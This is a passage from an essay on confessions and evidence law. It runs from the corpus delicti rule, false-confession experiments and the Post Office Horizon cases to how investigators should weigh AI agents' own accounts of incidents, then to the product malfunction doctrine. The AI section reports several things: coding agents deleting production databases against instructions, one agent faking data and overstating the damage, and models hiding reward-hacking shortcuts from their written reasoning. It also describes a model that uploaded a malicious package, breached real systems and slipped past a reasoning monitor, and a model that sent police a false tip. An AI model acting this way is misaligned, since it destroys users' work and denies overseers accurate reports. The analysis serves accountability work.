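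The rule also blocks true confessions to crimes that leave no trace. A smothered baby can look the same at autopsy as one that died naturally. Maria Nieves told her pastor, and later the police, that she had smothered her ten-month-old daughter, and an Arizona jury convicted her of murder. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2004 because the autopsy could not show that a crime had occurred. Three weeks earlier, Idaho's supreme court had applied a different rule and upheld a conviction on almost the same facts.

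Taylor bases his main argument for abolishing the rule on the Nieves case and treats Nieves's confession as true, though his own account leaves room for doubt. The defence had evidence that the baby had repeatedly lost consciousness in the days before her death, and a doctor testified that Nieves was psychotic when she confessed. The jury heard all this and believed the confession, but it could equally be the kind the rule exists to guard against, a false confession to a crime that never happened.

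It is hard to know how often the rule frees a guilty person. Taylor found more than 40 Arizona opinions that mentioned it between 1958 and the Nieves appeal, and only one of them overturned a conviction because of it. He thinks the rule does more harm when it keeps prosecutors from bringing charges at all, such as in assaults where the victim does not come to court, but nobody has counted those cases.

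The trustworthiness standard is difficult to apply because someone has to recognise a reliable confession. In *LaRosa*, the dispatcher described the caller as "very lucid", and the officer said his story was coherent. Those descriptions would help to rule out a delusion, but a person can tell a false story calmly. The visitor logs matched his account, but he would have appeared in them whether or not he had assaulted his daughter, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

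*Exhuming the body of the corpus delicti rule* (2007), a philosophy article, goes too far in defending the traditional rule. It argues that the federal standard either protects people too little or protects them only where it demands the same evidence as the traditional rule. Suppose the engineer who confessed to copying the weights names a rented server, and the hosting company confirms that the engineer rented it that morning. Renting a server is not a crime, so the traditional rule might still keep the confession out. But an engineer who had invented the story probably wouldn't have rented the server, so the record makes the confession considerably more believable.

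It would do so only if the engineer mentioned the server first. If investigators had already found the rental and asked about it, the matching detail might have come from them. A judge can check this with a complete recording of the interview, but probably not without one.

### Experiments on false confessions

Psychologists have tested how easily innocent people confess. In the best-known experiment, described in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) asked fewer than 80 students to type letters that another person read aloud. They told each student not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the program and destroy the data. After a minute the computer crashed, as the researchers had arranged, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key, although none of the students had.

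The reader, who was secretly working with the researchers, set either a slow or a fast pace. In half the sessions, she said she had seen the student hit the key. The experimenter then wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it. Later, the researchers checked whether students privately told someone else that they had caused the crash, and whether they made up details about how it happened.

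| Typing pace | False witness | Signed | Believed they had done it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Every innocent student in the last group signed. A signature obtained in those conditions is no evidence of guilt, because a guilty student could not have been more likely to sign. The invented details are a particular problem for the trustworthiness standard, because a judge could easily mistake them for the memories of someone who was there.

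The experiment has limits. Pressing a key by accident is not a crime, the penalty was only an angry phone call from the professor in charge, and a fast typist could wonder whether they had done it. It is probably harder to persuade people that they committed a murder. None of the students were guilty, so the experiment could not show how well confessions separate the guilty from the innocent.

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), Russano, Meissner and colleagues led some students to break the rules by helping another person with a problem they were supposed to solve alone. They then accused both the guilty and the innocent students of cheating. When the interviewer used no special tactics, 46% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent signed a confession. When the interviewer played down the offence and offered a deal, the figures rose to 87%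 and 43%.

So although the tactics produced more true confessions, they lowered the likelihood ratio of a confession from 46 ÷ 6, or about 7.7, to 87 ÷ 43, or about 2. If an interviewer starts with even odds that a student cheated, a confession raises the probability to about 88% with neither tactic, but only to about 67% with both.

### Convictions for crimes that never happened

The National Registry of Exonerations records people whom American courts convicted and later cleared, going back to 1989. In roughly a third of the cases known by 2020, no crime had occurred, according to Henry's *Smoke but No Fire* (2020). False confessions explain only some of these. Others began with a lying accuser, or with an accident that an expert mistook for arson or murder. In Houston, dozens of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the crime laboratory had tested the evidence, and the tests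 found nothing illegal.

The share casts doubt on Taylor's claim that false confessions to imaginary crimes are a tiny problem, though it is not an error rate, since cleared defendants are an unusual group. Taylor relies partly on the Innocence Project's finding that mistaken eyewitnesses cause more wrongful convictions than false confessions do. But the Innocence Project is known for using DNA to free prisoners, and DNA usually clears a prisoner by pointing to another culprit, so DNA cases will rarely include a crime that nobody committed.

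The Houston cases also show a gap in both rules, which apply to confessions made outside court. A defendant who pleads guilty before a judge generally gives up the trial at which the prosecutor would have had to produce the independent evidence.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Britain's Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers for theft after a computer system, Horizon, reported cash shortfalls. These sub-postmasters were mostly self-employed, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Horizon kept each branch's accounts and calculated how much cash should be in the till. If the manager counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

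A simple error could therefore make money appear to be missing. Suppose a branch holds £10,000, including a £2,000 deposit that Horizon has recorded twice. Horizon will show £12,000, and the manager will appear to be £2,000 short. Some managers made up such differences from their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

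More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The previous 11 years had 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon arrived in 1996. The rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Such a large rise after a change of software should have led the Post Office to suspect the software, although better accounting might also have exposed thefts that used to go unnoticed.

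In a civil case in 2019, a judge found that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could have caused apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then considered 42 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) and overturned 39. It considered whether Horizon was essential to each prosecution, with no independent evidence of an actual loss. In the three appeals that failed, Horizon was not essential.

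The court found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had failed to disclose them. The Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by insisting that the system was reliable. Managers had to show that no money was missing, although the Post Office held the records that might have helped them. The court held that the managers could not have had fair trials and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience.

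Most of the 42 had pleaded guilty. The case is named after Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire. Horizon showed the branch to be about £36,000 short. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction despite the plea. In 2024 Parliament cancelled most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute.

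England has no general corpus delicti rule, but one might not have protected the managers who went to trial. A court that needed only slight evidence of a theft could have accepted the Horizon printout. The trustworthiness standard might not have protected them either, because a manager's admission that £36,000 was missing would match the printout exactly. But the manager knew the figure only from Horizon, so the admission added almost no evidence beyond the printout.

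The Court of Appeal's test was better suited to software. The court looked for proof of the loss from outside the system whose accuracy was in dispute, such as a bank record or a customer's receipt. In the payments case, the bank's statement is independent proof that the $400,000 is missing, but not of the cause. If the operator showed a payments clerk a report that attributed the loss to a typing error, and the clerk replied "I must have done it", the reply would be no better evidence of the cause than the report.

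### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that the presumption is only a starting point, and that courts need many like it to get through their work. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act made prosecutors show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that section, and the presumption took its place.

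Sources disagree about what part the legal presumption of computer reliability played in the Horizon convictions. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* states that the Post Office relied on it. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there is no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Both could be right, since a court can assume that a computer works without naming the rule. Either way, a branch manager could hardly find a fault in software that the Post Office and its supplier controlled.

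The government has accepted that there is a problem. Its *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* summed up the present law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and asked for views on changing it. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would have made prosecutors show that the hardware and software behind their evidence were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Ministers objected that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so common should not be "above the law".

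A revised amendment, debated on 10 March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that French and German courts already demand more proof of reliability and still hold trials. But after meeting the minister, he believed that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Parallel Parliament shows that the amendment's sponsor withdrew it. The bill became law without it on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), so the presumption survived.

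New rules may not be able to remove the presumption about computer evidence. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same applies to computer evidence, the committee could make prosecutors disclose known faults and give defendants a better chance to challenge a system, but the presumption would remain until judges or Parliament changed it. Flinders (2026) reported in June, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, that people convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, were still trying to clear their names.

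If the payments case arose in England and prosecutors charged the clerk with fraud, the court would presume that the operator's software had produced its report correctly. The clerk would need evidence of a fault, and the most useful evidence would have been in the missing log. In the firm's civil claim against the operator, the operator would have to persuade the judge that its report was reliable, because Parliament repealed the civil counterpart of section 69 in 1995 and Mayer Brown notes that no presumption replaced it.

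## What an AI system or its developer says about an incident

If the log is gone, someone at the operator might ask the agent whether it sent the payment. The agent would probably give a fluent answer, perhaps with an apology and a list of the rules it had broken. Two customers received replies like that after coding agents, which write and run software, deleted their databases. In both cases, enough other evidence survived to check the replies.

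### The Replit agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when some queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds".

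Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one a live service depends on. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version, could not help. But Lemkin reported in a post on 19 July that the rollback had worked, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback covers database changes. Masad also said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

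So the agent had reported more damage than it had done. Its claim about "months of work" is also doubtful, because Lemkin had been working with it for nine days, according to a Fast Company article reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, although the contacts may have taken longer to collect. Nobody has produced evidence of the panic beyond the agent's own words.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and created a database of 4,000 fictional people. An agent that can write to the records investigators will later read can corrupt them, whether or not it intends to deceive. AI Investigations therefore advises investigators to establish whether the agent could write to its own record. The site found no published investigation of the Replit case, so the public has the agent's explanation of the deletion but no explanation that has been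 tested.

### The PocketOS agent

PocketOS, a small company, makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder described the loss of its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the hosting company, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production data and the recent backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

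Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking whether the volume was shared or reading Railway's documentation. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called the reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

Other evidence supports some of this confession. Crane published the deletion command, and Railway confirmed in a blog post, as summarised by daily.dev, that an agent used a token stored on disk to wipe the database. Crane also found the rules the agent listed consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with PocketOS's own. But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, and the deletion wasn't a git command. The agent applied the rule to the deletion anyway, though someone deciding who was at fault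 might read it more narrowly.

Only the agent's confession supports the claim that it guessed wrongly about the staging environment. It would have sent Railway the same command if it had never considered the question. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

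People also got the extent of the damage wrong. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that a deletion made through Railway's API was immediate and permanent. Customers could not undo such a deletion themselves, but Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* introduced a further error by mentioning a "30-hour outage". Crane had written that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup. The summary seems to have misreported the wait for an answer as an outage, and an investigator who counted it as a second source would be relying on a misreading of Crane's account.

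### Why a later account is not a memory

A language model generates a reply piece by piece, calculating each piece from its weights and the preceding text, called the context. While an agent's session is open, the context usually includes the commands the agent issued and their results, so the agent can describe these fairly accurately. But the context doesn't show why the model produced a command, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. If a user asks for the reason, the model generates one that fits the text.

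A new session starts without the text of the earlier one. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so they hold no trace of the earlier session either. Some products save notes and feed them into later sessions, and investigators should ask for these. Suppose there are no notes, and the operator opens a new session and types, "Why did you send $400,000 to the wrong account?" The model has no information about the event except the question, and its reply will probably repeat the amount, the mistake and the accusation.

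An agent can also lose part of its context while it is still working. When a session grows too long, the software may replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction to take no action. The most repeated explanation is that compaction had removed the instruction, but AI Investigations points out that this is the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it.

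### How far written reasoning matches conduct

Reasoning that a model writes before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can leave out something that influenced the model's decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

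Training can make a model's written reasoning omit more of what the model did. A model trained with rewards for good results may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. The following figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

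Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

Suppose reviewers investigating an incident start with even odds that a model took a shortcut, then find no mention of one in its reasoning. If models never mention shortcuts they didn't take, that absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.112 at the start of Google's run and 0.364 at the end. It would lower the probability of a shortcut from 50% to about 10% at the start, but only to about 27% at the end.

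OpenAI has tried to train models to report their own misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a version of GPT-5 followed each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. The researchers rewarded the report only for honesty, so a confession could not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

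The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases and hid it in 4.4%, it would be hiding almost half of its misconduct. The model also wrote each report straight after its answer, with the whole exchange still in its context, an advantage that an operator questioning an agent days later does not have. A court would also need to know how often a model confesses to things it did not do, as the Replit agent did when it wrote that every version of the database was gone.

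### What Claude's answers depended on

Anthropic had a rare chance to compare a model's statements with a complete record. In four incidents during security exercises, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told that the exercises had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation.

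The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the surrounding text led it to read them differently.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the transcript off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in about 88% of answers at the peak, soon after it committed to the upload. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the model published the package, then rose to about 40% after a compaction. An investigator could have obtained an admission or a denial from the same session, depending on when they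 asked.

The share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

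Even when the model's stated view changed, its behavior did not always change. The researchers edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to the upload, to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the edit. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

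Anthropic's heavy reliance on language models to classify the answers weakens these experiments, and its researchers consider the private-note effect fairly small. They still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their newer techniques, because they have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. But they needed the transcripts to discover how much the answers varied. An operator without a transcript gets a single reply and can't tell what a differently worded question would have produced.

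### When the developer admits something

People and companies rarely invent facts that damage them, so an admission against interest usually deserves more weight than a denial, but only the damaging part deserves it. When Anthropic first reported three of the security incidents on 30 July, it admitted that Claude had attacked real targets. It also gave a less damaging explanation, writing that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation. That explanation did not hold up, although the admission did, and Anthropic now regrets having made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

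A developer can misdiagnose its own system in good faith, especially if it relies on the system's own explanation. Automated checks can pick up the same error. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

An honest admission can also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found all four and no others of similar severity. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff so that it can conduct a separate investigation.

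In October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, and this time an outsider held a record of one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report of 9 October. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted a message that began, "I may have information regarding this case." The message then reported seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer.

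The tip is an example of a statement not based on memory. The model had not seen anyone, but it had a form for submitting information about a killing, and it wrote the kind of text people put in such forms.

The police could confirm much of the admission. They reported that the false tip came through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). It was dated 18 July, and their system had flagged it as spam, so nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the tip. A log kept for only 30 days would have expired by then. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

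Establishing what happened took both the police record and Anthropic's report. The police record showed that the tip had arrived, but the tip looked like a message from a person, and the police had no reason to suspect an AI company. Anthropic's report identified the sender.

The police cannot confirm everything, though. Anthropic reported that Claude's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. Only Anthropic has those instructions. Whether submitting forms was banned matters for responsibility, because it affects whether the model broke a rule or the people who wrote the rules left a gap. The same report describes models exploiting flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The servers' owners may have access records that could confirm the visits,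 but probably not the reasons for them.

### Testing an AI system's confession

The corpus delicti rule and the newer trustworthiness standard are useful tests of how much to believe an AI agent, although neither was written for machines and an agent isn't a defendant. Suppose the payments agent, questioned in a new session, replies that it followed hidden instructions in an invoice. The corpus delicti rule would require independent evidence of a fraud, while the trustworthiness standard would require evidence that the reply is reliable.

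| Other evidence | Does it show a crime? | Does it make the agent's reply more reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank statement shows $400,000 missing | No, an innocent error would look the same | Hardly, if the question mentioned the loss |
| Investigators find the invoice with hidden instructions | Yes, it points to fraud | Yes, if the agent described the invoice first and could not have looked it up |
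| The bank traces the order to the operator's server | No | A little, but a fault in the payment software would match too |
| Another session of the same model gives the same reply | No | Hardly, since both may be echoing the question |

The invoice could satisfy both tests, but only if investigators know what the agent had access to when it replied. An agent can pick up details from its tools as well as from an interviewer's questions. If it still had access to the firm's inbox, it could have found the invoice after being asked and based its confession on it. Investigators should therefore first save the inbox and any session notes, then cut off the agent's access, ask an open question and keep the full exchange. Similarly, AI Investigations' list of things not to do in the first hours starts with asking an agent why it acted.

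The older rule would reject even an accurate confession to misreading a digit, because misreading a digit isn't a crime. An investigator could adapt the rule to require independent evidence of an AI incident rather than of a crime. The PocketOS case would easily meet that requirement, since the command and Railway's account show the deletion and how it happened. The Philadelphia tip would also meet it if the only question were whether someone submitted the tip, but the police record does not identify the sender as an AI system.

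The adapted rule would still admit too much. Once independent evidence proved the PocketOS deletion, the agent's entire confession would be admitted, including the unsupported guess about the staging environment. The trustworthiness standard has the same weakness if a judge treats one confirmed detail as support for everything else. It is safer to test each statement separately, which for PocketOS means accepting the deletion but treating the reason for it as unproven.

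The operator could also measure how strongly an admission suggests that the agent made the error. It could pick 20 old payment errors known to be the agent's and 20 known to be employees', then ask the agent about each in a new session. If the agent accepted blame for 18 of its own errors and 15 of the employees', an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. The auditors' original odds of 1 to 2 would become 1.2 to 2, raising the probability from 33% to about 38%. This would test how the model answers questions, not how it acts, which can be tested by running a preserved model repeatedly.

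In the laboratory case, a journalist might ask the model whether it had tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. If it answered yes in a new session, without notes from the test, the older rule would disregard the answer because nothing else shows that the event took place. The newer standard could accept the answer only if the model also supplied a detail it could not otherwise have known, such as the address of a server that was later found in the laboratory's network records.

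## Inferring a defect when the product is gone or left no trace

A claimant who has neither a log nor a believable admission may still be able to rely on how the product failed. Under the malfunction doctrine, American courts can infer that a product was defective even if nobody can identify the defect. Like Scott's prosecutors, who had no body, the claimant has no broken part to show the jury and has to argue from the event itself and the weakness of other explanations. But the claimant only has to show that a defect is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the criminal one.

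### From a falling barrel to a defective product

The doctrine grew out of an older negligence rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of Boadle's warehouse and hit Byrne as he walked past. Byrne had no way of finding out what had happened inside. The court let a jury infer that Boadle had been negligent, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless.

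The malfunction doctrine infers a defect instead of negligence. That often suits an injured person better, because the seller of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. The best-known version is section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It lets a court infer that a defect caused the harm if the incident meets two conditions:

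1. It "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect".
2. In the particular case, it did not result solely from something else, such as misuse, a bad repair or wear after the sale.

The claimant's evidence must let a reasonable jury find that the most likely cause was a defect for which the manufacturer or seller is responsible. The claimant doesn't have to rule out every other cause with certainty.

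In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, the federal appeals judge Porter (2026) gives two reasons to apply the malfunction doctrine more cautiously than res ipsa loquitur. First, a carmaker has usually given up control of a car long before it crashes, and owners and mechanics may have damaged it since, whereas Boadle controlled the barrel when it fell. Second, the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer both that a defect caused the incident and that the defect was there when the product left the manufacturer, while res ipsa loquitur lets it infer only that the defendant was negligent.

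A product's age therefore matters a great deal. Courts have let juries infer a defect in a coffee maker that its owner had used once and in a month-old car that had been driven 143 miles. They have refused to allow that inference for a freezer that had worked for eight years. Another car was only four months old, but it had already had a major electrical repair, and the court thought a mechanic's carelessness was as likely a cause as a factory defect.

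To use the doctrine, a plaintiff must prove that the product malfunctioned. In the payments case, the firm would first need evidence that the agent sent the $400,000.

### The Mustang explosion

Florida's version of the doctrine is the *Cassisi* inference. If a product malfunctions during normal use and injures someone, a jury can usually presume that the product was defective when sold. The inference comes from *Cassisi v. Maytag*, a 1981 appeal over a clothes dryer that its owners blamed for a house fire.

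Robert Hetsler relied on that inference after his Ford Mustang exploded in 2017, according to Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026). Another company, Roush Performance, had fitted the 2016 model with a supercharger. Hetsler suffered severe burns and lost his hands. He remembered little of the blast. He said he had been asleep in a parking lot at 3 a.m. with the engine idling, but later said he had been driving. Experts never established the cause, although one theory was that leaking brake fluid had caught fire. Ford's lawyers suggested at one point that Hetsler had been smoking.

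In 2024 a jury awarded $103 million against Ford. The appeal court upheld the award in 2025 without giving reasons, and Ford asked for a written opinion so that it could take the case to the Florida Supreme Court. The appeal court issued the opinion on 31 July 2026. Ford had argued that courts had stretched the inference of a defect too far and should limit it to products that run by themselves, such as washers and dryers. But Florida courts had applied it to vehicles for years, and the judges complained that Ford had not offered "any standard with which to measure the limits" of the inference.

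Ford also blamed the Roush modifications for a possible brake fluid leak. The judges found that experts on both sides had testified that Roush did not alter the relevant brake parts and would not have caused a leak. Ford had left that testimony out of its opening brief.

The court expressly did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to use the inference, so the decision is a weaker endorsement of it than the size of the award suggests. Ford lost because its arguments were inadequate. At least one judge seems to have wanted the court to rehear the appeal, since Carlton Fields' *Florida Appeals Court Decisions Week of July 27* (2026) also lists a "dissental" in the case, meaning a dissent from a refusal to rehear. A better-prepared manufacturer could still persuade a Florida court to narrow the inference.

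### When the claimant can still inspect the product

A month later, Ford won a case in which the evidence of a malfunction was at least as direct. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the U.S. Virgin Islands in September 2016. She testified that the airbags went off for no reason, hit her and filled the car with smoke, and that she then crashed into a hillside. The weather was clear, traffic was light, and she was sober.

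The car's restraint control module detects crashes, fires the airbags and is supposed to record each crash or airbag deployment. When experts for both sides downloaded its data, they found no record of either. They did find old fault codes, some involving the circuits that fire the airbags. Coates's expert called the codes very suspicious but could not link them to the accident. He recommended taking the module apart and also wanted to find and test a front sensor that the inspectors had been unable to locate, but nobody did either.

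Coates argued that the blank record was the "functional equivalent of destruction" because it deprived her of the best evidence through no fault of her own. Porter disagreed, because the doctrine exists to help people who cannot examine the product, and Coates still had the car, the airbag system and the module. She was "theoretically capable" of proving a specific defect, and the court would not let her rely on an inference when a more thorough inspection might have produced the missing evidence. By contrast, an earlier Virgin Islands claimant could use the doctrine because a mechanic had thrown the airbag system away.

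The court also ruled that Coates would lose even if the doctrine applied, because the Explorer was 14 years old when it crashed, had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs, and had covered more than 93,000 miles. Coates pointed out that it had given her no trouble before, but that hurt her case, since a factory defect would have had years to appear.

In *Coates*, the court was predicting what the Virgin Islands' own supreme court would decide. Courts elsewhere disagree about whether the doctrine applies to a product that still exists. Porter notes that most of the courts that allowed this did not discuss the question. His reasoning is therefore likely to influence other judges, and it raises a difficulty for AI.

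Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to set the dose on its infusion pumps, and one pump gives a patient a fatal overdose. The activity log is gone, but the developer still has the weights. Porter's rule excludes the inference when the product was "available to the plaintiff for inspection". If the developer refuses to let the family's experts examine the model, the product exists but isn't available to them, much as the inside of the warehouse wasn't available to Byrne. The family should therefore be able to use the doctrine.

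The developer could change that by offering access. If the family's experts then skipped an obvious test, the case would look like *Coates*, with the missing log in place of the missing crash record. The case would be harder if they ran every reasonable test and found nothing. An engineer who opens an airbag module can look for a damaged circuit, but a large model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them why it gave a particular wrong dose. A literal reading of "theoretically capable" would deny the family the inference because they had an inspection that was never likely to help. A fairer rule would depend on whether the inspection could realistically have revealed the defect.

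### Software that kept no record of its failure

A federal judge in California had already taken roughly that approach to software. Toyota's recalls in 2009 and 2010 for possible unintended acceleration led to many lawsuits. Some owners complained only that their cars had lost value, and Toyota settled those federal suits for about $1.6 billion, according to Claims Journal. Others said that a car had accelerated by itself and injured someone. Because a computer opened the throttle in these cars, a software fault could have caused the acceleration, but so could a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

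NASA engineers examined the electronics at the request of the US road-safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained the large throttle openings drivers had described. But they warned that testing could not prove such a complex system safe, and that a lack of proof against the system did not clear it of blame.

Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, then spent about 18 months with a team examining Toyota's code on behalf of injured drivers. They worked in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. His courtroom slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several things that NASA did not know. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, an area of working memory, was 41% full at its peak. Barr put the figure at 94%, which left much less margin before the stack overflowed and overwrote other data. NASA also wrongly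 believed that the main chip's memory had hardware protection against random errors.

Barr described a chain of events that could make the car accelerate:

1. The Camry's software ran 24 small programs, called tasks, that were all supposed to keep running. A bug or a hardware error could change a single bit of memory and stop one of them, which Barr called task death.
2. One large task, which he called Task X, worked out how far to open the throttle. If it died, the accelerator pedal no longer had any effect.
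3. A separate task went on driving the throttle motor, using the last command it had received or a corrupted one.
4. Most of the fail-safes and fault codes depended on Task X, so they stopped as well. A watchdog, a timer meant to restart failed software, could not detect the death of most tasks.
5. When the driver restarted the car, the software ran normally and no record of the failure remained.

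In one road test, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph sped up to more than 90 after a software task stopped running, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The testers had caused the fault deliberately, so the test showed what would happen after such a fault but not how often one occurs in ordinary driving. Testing could hardly have established that frequency, because any of the 2²⁴ (more than 16 million) combinations of the 24 tasks might stop, at any speed and pedal position. A Toyota spokesperson quoted by OC Weekly said the claimants' experts had "never replicated unintended acceleration in a Toyota vehicle".

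### How the St. John case survived without an identified defect

In April 2009, Ida St. John, who was 83, stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car shot forward without her touching the accelerator, and that braking had no effect. The car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance.

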